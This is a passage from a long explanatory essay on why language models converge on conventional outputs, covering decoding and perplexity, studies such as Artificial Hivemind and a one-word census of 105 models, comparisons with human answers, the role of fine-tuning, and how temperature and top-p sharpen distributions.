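Human text had a perplexity of 12.38. When the software always took the most probable token, perplexity fell to 1.50 and 74% of the passages got stuck in a loop. Beam search keeps several candidate texts going at once and returns the most probable one it finds. Its text had a perplexity of 1.48, and 29% of the passages looped. One beam-search continuation of a story about unicorns in the Andes repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over.

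With 64 or more candidates, beam search on the unicorn story returned no text at all. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) mentions a similar result from machine translation, where the most probable translation is often an empty string. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so longer texts tend to be less probable. The mode of a model's distribution over whole texts can therefore be an empty string rather than bland prose.

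Holtzman and colleagues suggested that human text is less probable because people avoid stating the obvious, an idea they took from the philosopher Paul Grice. They doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) complicates this explanation with evidence that loops in a model's output come at least partly from its training data. It found a strong correlation between the loops and repetition in the data, and the loops became much less common when the researchers reduced models' attention to repeated words during training.

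The coin example gives another reason, which doesn't depend on a theory of conversation. If people chose each word at random using the model's probabilities, their texts would still be much less probable than text found by searching for the most probable output. Surprisingly, text drawn at random from GPT-2's full distribution was less predictable than human text, with a perplexity of 22.73, and was often incoherent. One passage described a migration of "umidauda", which don't exist.

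If GPT-2 had matched the distribution of human text, its random draws would have had about the same perplexity as human text. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the tens of thousands of improbable tokens at each step, which together got too much probability. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) warns against drawing straight from a model's typical set, because the model's distribution differs from that of human language, so an output can be typical of the model without being typical of what people write.

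### Where good writing lies

Meister and colleagues proposed that text seems human when the information it contains is close to the entropy of natural language. To test this, they generated stories and news summaries with two models of the time, using several sampling methods, and paid people to rate them. The human-written texts and the best-rated model texts both clustered around the model's entropy. The worst-rated texts mostly contained much less information, meaning they were too probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got better ratings on average than texts outside that range.

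On this scale, texts do cluster in the middle, but good writing is part of that cluster. Dull, repetitive texts are in one tail, and texts like the passage about the umidauda are in the other. This is nearly the reverse of the bell-curve picture, which puts dull work in the middle and brilliant work in the tails.

Meister and colleagues cautioned that the formal theory of typical sets doesn't strictly apply to language models, because it assumes a process whose statistics stay stable over time. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) have since proved a version that doesn't need this assumption. They show that in a long text sampled from a model, the average information per token is almost always close to the average entropy of the distributions the tokens were drawn from. They also show that such texts are a vanishingly small fraction of all grammatical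 texts.

Their theorem does not measure quality, however. It compares each text with the probability distributions the model produced while generating it, and a text stuck in a loop can pass this comparison because its information and entropy are both close to zero.

More recently, Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether more probable answers are more often correct. They used models from the Qwen and Olmo families, eight methods of choosing tokens, and questions on mathematics, coding, medicine and other subjects. Across different questions in the same test, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct, but probability was a poor guide to which of several answers to the same question was right. Settings that produced more probable answers also did not reliably improve accuracy. A likely reason is that models answer easy questions both confidently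 and correctly, which creates a correlation across questions but doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to a hard one.

This is compatible with Meister and colleagues' result, since a very low probability may still be a sign of a poor answer. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that probability works better as a minimum threshold for filtering out poor answers than as something to maximise.

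Every long text has a minuscule probability, so low probability can't distinguish excellent work. A good text may still contain improbable choices. Holtzman and colleagues found that human writing rarely stays highly predictable for several words in a row and repeatedly uses less likely, more informative ones. But these choices occur at particular points in a fairly predictable text, and a text with them everywhere would be unreadable.

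O'Reilly's trade-off between accuracy and brilliance also depends on having only one dimension, where reducing the standard deviation shrinks both tails. With many dimensions, a developer could in principle reduce the variation in some and leave others alone. A model that always gives the right date for the fall of Constantinople could still write a hundred different stories set there. Whether actual training is this selective is an empirical question that the shape of a bell curve can't answer.

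### Where the picture still works

The bell-curve picture does work for a single measured feature. About a quarter of Daniels's men were close to average in height, so a designer concerned only with height could have found plenty of average men. The same is true of sentence length, reading difficulty or any other number measured from a text. If human reports average 20 words per sentence and nearly all of a model's reports average between 19 and 21, it is fair to say that the model produces the middle of that distribution.

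Short answers have few dimensions too. If 70% of people choose the common option on each of three independent features, 34% of human answers take the common option every time. With two features, 49% do. When an answer consists of one choice, the most probable answer is also the one people usually give. The most probable output differs from a typical one only as the number of choices grows, so evidence about essays doesn't automatically apply to one-word answers, or vice versa.

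Features of real text are also correlated, which makes the figure of 1 in 1,250 too low. A letter that opens with "Dear Sir or Madam" is unlikely to close with "cheers". If the 20 features fell into five groups of four, and the features in each group always went together, there would be only five independent choices, and 17% of human texts would be conventional in every respect. If all 20 always went together, the figure would be 70%. Nobody knows how many independent choices a typical essay contains, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Daniels's table suggests that correlation can weaken the effect greatly without removing it.

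The middle also depends on the prompt, as McBride acknowledges. According to the Substack essay *can ai be creative*, a plain request for a story gets the most generic plot, setting and protagonist. Specifying a genre, setting and kind of protagonist gives much more interesting results, but on inspection the story is still the most generic one that fits those constraints.

Both observations can be true of the same story. In the example with 20 independent features, suppose a user asks for uncommon options on 6 of them and the model takes the most common option on the other 14. The story then has 14 common features, exactly the human average, so it looks normally varied among stories in general. But among human stories that share those 6 uncommon features, only about 1 in 147 takes the most common option on everything else. If the model takes the most common option 95% of the time on each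 of the other 14 features, about half of its stories for that prompt will be the same in all 20 respects.

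## How similar the outputs are, within one model and across models

Several research groups have measured how often models repeat themselves and one another, and their results depend a good deal on what they count as similar. Most either compare embeddings of whole answers or count how often short answers are identical.

### Embedding similarity and exact matching

Embedding similarity is usually a cosine. If a program turns two texts into the lists of numbers $u$ and $v$, their similarity is

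$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists are proportional and close to 0 for most pairs of unrelated texts. The method works on answers of any length and can detect when two sentences mean nearly the same thing, even if they share few words. But the score depends on topic, vocabulary, format and length as well as ideas, and you can't tell from the score alone which of them made two texts similar. For one collection of metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues got an average similarity of 0.805 with OpenAI's embedding program and 0.831 with Google's.

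Exact matching avoids these problems by using answers short enough that identical ones can be counted. Parikh (2026) chose this method for *The One-Word Census* after a pilot test in which an embedding measure ranked the Chinese model Ernie 4.5 as having the most unusual content. On inspection, its answers stood out for their wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, Ernie was more conventional than most models and gave almost no unique answers.

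However, one-word answers leave out most of what people use models for. They have no tone, structure or argument, and a model that always says "oak" when asked to name a tree might still write varied essays about trees. Exact matching also counts all differences equally, so "oak" is as far from "maple" as from "baobab".

### The Artificial Hivemind measurements

Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, and used 100 of them to compare models. One request was for a short blurb introducing a religion called The Next Exodus Society. They sampled 50 responses to each request from each model, using a temperature of 1 and excluding the least probable tokens.

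When one model answered the same request 50 times, the answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. In one example, two models returned identical text. The paper that reported these results won a Best Paper Award in December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to the University of Washington's *Allen School researchers earn NeurIPS Best Paper Award for Artificial Hivemind effect* (2026).

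A similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to different requests, which has a median of about 0.11. One such pair consists of the blurb for the invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any coherent writer would score above that baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and usually a format, whether or not they share an idea.

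Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor in which time is a river and another in which it steals hours like a thief. They used answers from 43 of the original models, shared by Jiang and colleagues, and sorted the answers by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, a program grouped the answers by embedding. For 15 requests, the model Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea of each answer.

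The median similarity of these different-idea pairs was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second, and 32% and 20% of them, respectively, scored above 0.8. So two answers can easily pass 0.8 without sharing an idea. But when Jiang and colleagues compared all pairs of answers to the same request, 61% scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among different-idea pairs, so some convergence remains after the stricter comparison.

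The stricter comparison may also be a little too strict, because its different-idea pairs come from language models. If models share a way of writing about a topic, that style raises the baseline and hides part of the convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that settling the question would require human answers to the same requests.

An average similarity can also hide how the answers are distributed. Suppose two answers with different ideas have a similarity of 0.7 and two with the same idea have 0.9 (the second figure is invented). An average of 0.8 then means that half of all pairs share an idea. This would happen if about 70% of the answers had one idea and the rest each had their own, since 0.7² is 0.49. But the average could also be 0.8 if every answer had the same idea in different words.

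### One image of time, with a tail

Counting ideas avoids this ambiguity, and Schaeffer and colleagues did so for the metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had plotted theirs on a two-dimensional map and described two main clusters, one of rivers and one of weavers. In the answers Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models, 90.2% used the river, compared with 80.5% from newer models. Only 3.3% used weaving, slightly fewer than the 4.5% that used thieves. The metaphors therefore have one dominant image and a long tail of rare ones, which makes them more concentrated than the original description of two clusters implied.

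Much of the tail comes from answers that give several metaphors at once. In the collection from newer models, 132 of the 750 answers did this, all from five of the 15 models. Among the 617 answers that gave one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of images was 1.86. The effective number is how many equally common options would have the same entropy, so these answers were slightly less varied than an even split between two images.

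Schaeffer and colleagues also had Claude label the ideas in metaphors about twelve topics, including time, love, travel and the Internet. On average, the most common idea for a topic accounted for only 48% of the answers that Claude could classify.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how easily models can be told apart. For each request, they pooled 1,250 answers, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 that most resembled one another. Those 50 came from about eight models on average. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own kind of answer. If the models were interchangeable, they would have come from about 22, the number expected when drawing 50 answers at random. The equivalent figure for 25 people is unknown.

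Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they didn't use the paid participants' answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them. People also repeat one another. Many would complete "as busy as a" with the same word, and comparing time to a river is at least as old as Heraclitus.

Jiang and colleagues revised *Artificial Hivemind* on October 6, 2026, at most a few weeks after the critique, which they don't cite. They still report a "pronounced Artificial Hivemind effect" and name rivers and weavers as the two groups of time metaphors. They discuss limitations more cautiously, conceding that this division may oversimplify and that embedding similarity may miss part of the variation in creative writing. They also call some convergence among models "statistically expected" and leave its cause open.

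### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh gave 96 prompts to 105 models from more than 20 developers. Nearly all the prompts have the form "Name a tree" or "Name a tool", and one is a request to pick a word. Each ends with an instruction to reply with one word. Every model answered each prompt up to eight times, in separate conversations at a requested temperature of 1.

Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% of the answers for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. Answers were least concentrated for virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up 23%. When the models could give any word, 372 of their 816 answers (46%) were "serendipity", although it is rare in ordinary text. The next most common answer was "apple", with 44.

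The models still agreed without the one-word instruction. They named the oak 95% of the time, and the shares for roses, apples and the colour blue also changed little. Names of people were an exception. Picasso was the most common painter when the answer had to be one word, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common when it could be longer.

Parikh compared the 87 models from major developers with the other 18, which were mostly small models or models tuned for role play. "Serendipity" made up 49% of the word choices in the first group and 28% in the second, so weak models don't explain the similarity.

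When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to agree on the second most common. Mustard accounts for 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, Tesla for 95% of the inventors other than Edison, and broccoli for 83% of the vegetables other than carrots. Some of these percentages are based on few answers. Carrots made up 92% of 828 answers, so only about 66 named another vegetable. Each model answered eight times, so as few as nine models could have given all 66. Mango's 77% share of the fruits other than apples is more reliable because it is based on about 140 answers.

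### How Parikh scores a model

To compare models, Parikh calculates how surprising each answer is, given what all the other models said. This uses the definition of information from the previous section, $-\log_2 p$, and estimates $p$ from the other models' answers:

$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\operatorname{count}(a) + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $\operatorname{count}(a)$ is the number of times the other models gave answer $a$, $N$ is the total number of their answers in the category, and $V$ is the number of distinct answers. Without the 1 added to the count, an answer that no other model gave would have zero probability and infinite surprisal.

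Take a model that chose "serendipity" in all eight runs. Leaving out its own answers, 364 of the remaining 808 are "serendipity", and there are 122 distinct words, so

$$s = -\log_2 \frac{364 + 1}{808 + 122} = -\log_2 0.392 \approx 1.35 \text{ bits}$$

If the model had said "apple" eight times, only 36 of the other models' answers would have matched, and the score would be 4.65 bits. A word that no other model chose would score 9.86 bits. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models.

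This table gives the overall scores of ten models, each averaged over all the model's answers. The last column, which measures repetition within a model, is Parikh's ratio of distinct answers to runs, multiplied by eight.

| Model | Average surprisal (bits) | Answers other than the most common one | Distinct answers in eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.23 | 55% | 3.6 |
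| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 | 55% | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.98 | 43% | 1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 41% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 35% | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.30 | 30% | 1.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 | 30% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.20 | 30% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21% | 1.2 |

Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, has the highest score of the 105 models, and Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest. A score of 1.00 corresponds to a typical probability of 50% among the other models, and a score of 5.30 to about 2.5%. Small differences in the middle of the ranking mean little because the margins of error overlap.

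Unusual answers aren't always valid. Parikh checked a sample of 22 answers that only Phi-4 had given, and 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the other seven didn't belong to the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

A model can also get a high score either by varying its answers or by repeating unusual ones. WizardLM-2's answers vary because it samples widely. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, its score fell from 3.04 to 0.94, the lowest of any model. Claude Fable 5 repeats unusual answers, naming gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. It repeats itself about as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash does but differs more from other models, so variety within a model is separate from variety across models.

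Setting the temperature to zero made no difference to how much the answers varied for 47 of the 105 models, including all the Claude models and every GPT model since GPT-5, so it couldn't serve as a test for them. Their scores describe the services as people use them, with the provider's choice of sampling settings.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, is one of those defaults. Among 25 models that let users turn it off, 22 gave more conventional answers to these prompts with the default reasoning setting than with reasoning off. The average surprisal across all 25 was 1.54 bits with the default setting and 2.10 bits with reasoning off.

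### Whether newer models are more alike

Two studies have looked for a trend over time and reached different conclusions about how general it is. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) sorted 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 into nine successive periods and compared answers from different companies' models within each period. It used the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and the Alternative Uses Test, a psychological test that asks for creative uses of a common object. It measured distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a lower number means more similar answers.

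On the Alternative Uses Test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The direction stayed the same in all 1,000 reruns of the analysis with different selections of models, but the drop on the 100 requests is small given how much models changed over those three years.

The larger change is harder to interpret because Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text and didn't control for its length. If newer models write longer lists, the lists may share more words even if the ideas are no less original. Patel and colleagues also measured only how much the answers resemble one another, though they conclude that models are becoming less creative.

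Parikh found no trend common to all the companies. Across 58 models from six of them, surprisal fell slightly with successive releases (a correlation of −0.27). But successive releases also differ in size, and when Parikh compared models of similar size, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

The trend differs between companies. Surprisal fell from 2.06 bits for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for its GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen models also became more conventional. Claude models did too until Opus 4.5, which reached the bottom of the ranking. Several later Claude models moved away from the consensus, though Fable 5.1 moved back towards it. The surprisal of DeepSeek's models rises and falls from version to version. DeepSeek v3.2 has twice the surprisal of v3-0324, although both descend from the same pretrained model, so their later training must account for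 the difference.

The two studies also use different comparison groups. Patel and colleagues compare models with others from the same period, while Parikh compares every model with the whole collection. Models from one period can become more similar to each other even if some of them move away from the answers older models gave most often.

### Comparison with people

Wenger and Kenett's *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), published in PNAS Nexus as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), includes the human answers that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks, although for different tasks. Wenger and Kenett gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The Alternative Uses Test asked for uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. In Forward Flow, participants start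 from a given word and keep writing the next word that comes to mind. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* gives an example that runs from fire to candle, wax, hair, comb, honey, bee, stripes and zebra.

For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett used only seven models, each from a different company, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity. They measured an answer's originality by its distance from the prompt or the distance between its words. They measured variety by the average distance between different participants' answers.

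| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as people when scored individually, and slightly more original on two of the tests. But the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's answers did. Emily Wenger told Duke University that language models are "less creative as a population than humans". The last two columns support this if "creative" means varied, but the first two don't show that any individual model is less creative than people.

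Part of the difference between models and people seems to come from phrasing and length. Models gave longer answers than people to the first version of the Alternative Uses Test prompt, so Wenger and Kenett reworded it until the lengths were closer. They also repeated the comparison with one-word uses only, which phrasing and length affect least. Variety was then 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a gap half the size of the original.

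Using models from different companies made the responses only slightly more varied. On a larger set of objects, five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441, and the seven unrelated models had 0.445. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be imaginative and promised them $200 for the highest score, the distance on the Alternative Uses Test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human 0.738. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492.

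Some participants may have used a chatbot. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of the original 114 as suspected bots and compared the rest with people tested in person in earlier research. Answers were similarly varied in both groups. Any undetected chatbot answers would probably have made people look more alike, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between people and models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but later results from Patel and colleagues give no sign that newer ones have become more varied.

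Parikh also compared models with people, using published records of what American students named when researchers gave them a category. In 20 categories that match the census, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. Oak was the first tree named by 31% of the students. At that rate, three students answering independently would all say oak about 3% of the time. At the models' rate of 95%, three independent answers would all match 86% of the time.

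Countries are the largest exception. Two-thirds of the students named the United States, where they lived, but models named it only twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. A model has no home country, so its greater variety here is weak evidence about the other categories.

This isn't a matched experiment. The students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh counted only the first, whereas the prompt asked the models for a single answer. For six of the categories, the comparison uses an earlier group of 44 models because the students had seen a different wording. The 20 categories also tend to have an obvious best-known example, and the students were a narrow group, tested around 2004. A broader group of people would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap.

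Counting eight answers from each model and one from each student might also distort the result. Parikh therefore gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in each of the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students.

The models gave 92% of their votes to answers that at least one student had also given, but the models and the students had the same favourite in only 5 of the 14 categories. The second most common answer among people can also be very rare among models. Orange was the first fruit that 14% of the students named, but the models named it in only 3 of 828 answers. So even when nearly all models agree on an answer, it may not be the one that most people would give.

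## How training text and sampling favour common answers

Base models' answers can look much more varied than those of the chatbots made from them. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked the base and fine-tuned assistant versions of Qwen3-14B 200 questions, ten times each, and grouped answers that shared many word pairs. The ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.26 groups for the base model and 3.58 for the assistant. The study concludes that fine-tuning, not pretraining, causes the sameness. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) likewise found that answers from Olmo 3's base model were nearly three times as far apart in meaning as those from its fine-tuned versions.

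Fortier and colleagues argue the opposite, that the sameness is already in the base model and appears with the right prompt. They tested three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on metaphors for five topics, taking 100 metaphors per topic. For time, the bare prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which the model continued. Llama 3.1 compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm, and one of its continuations for nostalgia was "a form of schizophrenia".

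A second prompt was the same except that it began "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might. With this prompt, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors. This table shows each model's most common image with that opening.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
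| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

Time is the extreme case. For the other topics, the most common image usually made up well under half of the answers. Some of the extra variety from the bare prompt may be due to untidy output, because the continuations often didn't have the form "nostalgia is a something" and the program that extracted the images sometimes couldn't find one.

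Example metaphors had a similar effect. When the examples were three well-worn metaphors about other topics, 82% of the metaphors for time compared it to a river. When the examples were three less familiar metaphors that still made sense, 27% compared time to a river, and 71% compared it to neither a river nor a thief.

This is roughly what a good predictor of documents should do. A list that starts with clichés will probably continue with clichés, and a reply that starts "Sure! Happy to help" will probably continue with something safe. Pretraining teaches a model a different distribution of metaphors for each kind of document, and some of these distributions are narrow. In terms of the law of total variance, much of a base model's variety lies between contexts, so holding the context fixed removes it. That would reconcile the two sets of results, though it wouldn't show that the narrow distributions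 are accurate, because Fortier and colleagues didn't check how often people who write in this helpful style choose a river.

### Many distributions before fine-tuning, one after

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, looked for these distributions in a simpler setting. They gave two base models 15 tasks with a limited set of answers, such as naming a random digit or rolling a die. They wrote 100 openings for the answer, including "drum roll... your lucky number is:" and "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 answers for each.

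The base models' most common answers depended heavily on the opening. One wording produced mostly 7s, while another produced 1 most often. After supervised fine-tuning, all the openings led to nearly the same distribution. This distribution closely matched what one of the 100 openings had already produced in the base model.

The best match among 100 candidates will be fairly good, so the match alone proves little. The stronger evidence is that the fine-tuned model's distributions were much closer to the chosen one than the base model's other distributions were. But the method didn't work for open-ended tasks. For colour names and one-word metaphors about time, the 100 openings did not reveal the base distribution that fine-tuning had supposedly selected.

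Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, made a large base model's output less varied without retraining it. The base model wrote the answers, but a small fine-tuned model supplied the next word whenever the base model's most probable token had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early in the answer, and a few were enough to make the rest much more predictable.

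Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six of the most popular answers in each category of the One-Word Census. The base models already ranked the census's top answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. But when they answered freely, the top answer made up only 5% to 25% of their output, partly because base models don't always answer the question. Pretraining therefore seems to do much to determine which answer ranks first, but less to determine how often models give it.

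### What one training example can change

Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples of instructions and answers, plus 30 metaphors to teach it the format. None of the 30 involved the five topics or the images under study. The fine-tuned model still produced one image more often than any other for each topic: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt, a map for language and a compass for hope. The most common image made up 39% of the answers on average.

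They then repeated the training with one extra metaphor per topic, and changed which image it used:

- When the extra metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers, depending on the topic.
- When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. For time this was the thief, the favourite of the Olmo and Qwen base models.
- When it used an implausible image involving food, such as time as a sandwich, the image never appeared. Asked for a metaphor about time in the same words as the training example, the model still wrote about rivers 48% of the time.

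Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This is too strong, because in their own data models did converge on the sandwich metaphor once the training set contained it five to seven times. An unlikely image needs several examples instead of the one that a likely image needs. Fortier and colleagues reply that even one example is a generous test, since models converge on many answers that never occur in their fine-tuning data.

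Fine-tuning also changed some of the models' favourite answers. With the "Sure! Happy to help" opening, the Llama base model's top image was a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope. After training on examples that mentioned none of the topics, the top images were a photograph, a map and a compass. Only the river and the shadow remained the top images for their topics. Parikh also found an answer that fine-tuning apparently introduced. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never replied "serendipity" in 199 attempts at picking a word, but after supervised fine-tuning that was the most common reply, at 14%.

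The fine-tuning experiments tested one small model on metaphors about five topics. They used about a thousand training examples, too few to stand in for the millions that developers use, and Fortier and colleagues did not test the effect of changing the whole mixture of examples.

### Whether models repeat the most frequent word

Most favourite answers do not seem to be explained simply by how frequent the word is in the training text. Parikh looked up how common each answer is in English. In 82 of the 96 categories, models gave at least one word that is more common than the top answer. "Potato" is about three times as common in English as "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetables that models named. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

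Within a category, the models tended to choose more common words more often, with an average correlation of 0.30. But frequency falls far short of explaining how far the favourite answer leads. On average, the models gave their favourite 63% of the time, while a program drawing from the same answers in proportion to their frequency would give it 12% of the time.

Overall word frequency is a crude measure of what pretraining teaches, though. Log loss rewards a model for matching what comes next in a particular context, and "potato" appears in print mostly in recipes, not in answers to "Name a vegetable". Parikh didn't measure how often each vegetable follows a request like that, which would be more relevant. The American students' answers give a rough idea, and their favourites were only about half as dominant as the models'. If training text resembles the students' answers, frequency in the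 right context might explain why models name carrots more often than potatoes, but not why they name carrots almost every time.

Models favour particular answers even to puzzles that nobody has written about, which frequency in text can hardly explain. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave models abstract puzzles in which five items each take a different value, subject to rules such as "E1 is not in V2". Each puzzle had two, four or six valid solutions, and the prompt allowed any of them. In the puzzles with six, a model's most common solution made up 58% to 72% of its valid answers, compared with the 26% expected if it had chosen evenly at random. Pairs of models from different families had the same favourite in 63% to 81% of the puzzles, against about 30% by chance.

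Hou and Tang could often predict a model's most frequent answer. The models behaved as if they started with the item that had the fewest options left, tried its values in the order listed, and reported the first complete solution. On new puzzles, this rule predicted the most frequent answer 63% to 69% of the time, compared with 21% for a random guess. When the researchers reversed the order of the values in the prompt, the solution that the rule now predicted gained about 40 percentage points.

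The rule describes the models' answers, not the computation that produces them, and the models had all been fine-tuned. Still, it shows that an answer can also become the default by being the first acceptable one that a common procedure reaches. No comparable rule exists yet for metaphors or trees.

### When the right answer is improbable

The pull toward common text also causes mistakes on questions with only one right answer. In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested five models on mechanical tasks such as reversing a list of words and decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the rot-13 messages correctly when the original sentence was probable, but only 13% when it was improbable, although the procedure is identical. It decoded "chanted" as "changed" in a message about people's names that "were chanted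 for security reasons". When counting words in a list, models were often more accurate if the total was a multiple of ten.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate output fits the input, and the second measures how common that output is in general. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second factor wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that a model's decoding is noisy, so that "chanted" fits the coded message only ten times as well as "changed". If "changed" is 50 times as common in such a sentence, it ends up five times as probable as "chanted".

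This resembles real regression toward the mean more closely than the river metaphor does. Someone who knows the average height and has one noisy measurement of a man's height should guess a value between the two. The noisier the measurement, the closer the guess should be to the average. By the same logic, the pull toward common text should weaken as models get better at the task.

Newer models mostly show the same pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on some of the same tasks. o1 did better than earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens on improbable answers.

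*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six models. Their combined accuracy was 80.3% without reasoning and 99.3% with high reasoning. On one question, GPT-5.4 went from 0 correct answers out of 100 without reasoning to 100 out of 100 with it. At 99% accuracy, any remaining pull toward probable answers can't cause many errors on such a task, but the test didn't compare probable with improbable answers, so it can't show that the pull is gone.

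Reasoning doesn't help in the same way when there is no wrong answer to correct. In Parikh's census, reasoning made most models' answers more conventional.

### Temperature and top-p

Sampling software can concentrate the answers further. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, a temperature of $T$ changes the token's probability to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

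where $p_i$ is the probability at a temperature of 1. At $T = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so the software squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Take three answers, each a single token, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, and dividing by 0.38 gives about 66%, 24% and 11%.

| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
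|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 7% | 1% |

Temperature can change which idea is most likely, even though it never changes the order of the tokens. Suppose one idea has a 40% chance and always begins with the same token, while another has a 60% chance split equally among three possible first tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the 40% token gets a weight of 0.16, and the three 20% tokens get 0.04 each, or 0.12 together, so the first idea's chance rises to 57%. A low temperature can therefore favour an idea with one standard wording over a more popular idea that people phrase in several ways.

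The other common setting is top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling. The software ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set $V$ whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. It discards the rest and rescales:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V} p_j} \quad \text{for tokens in } V, \text{ and } 0 \text{ for all others}$$

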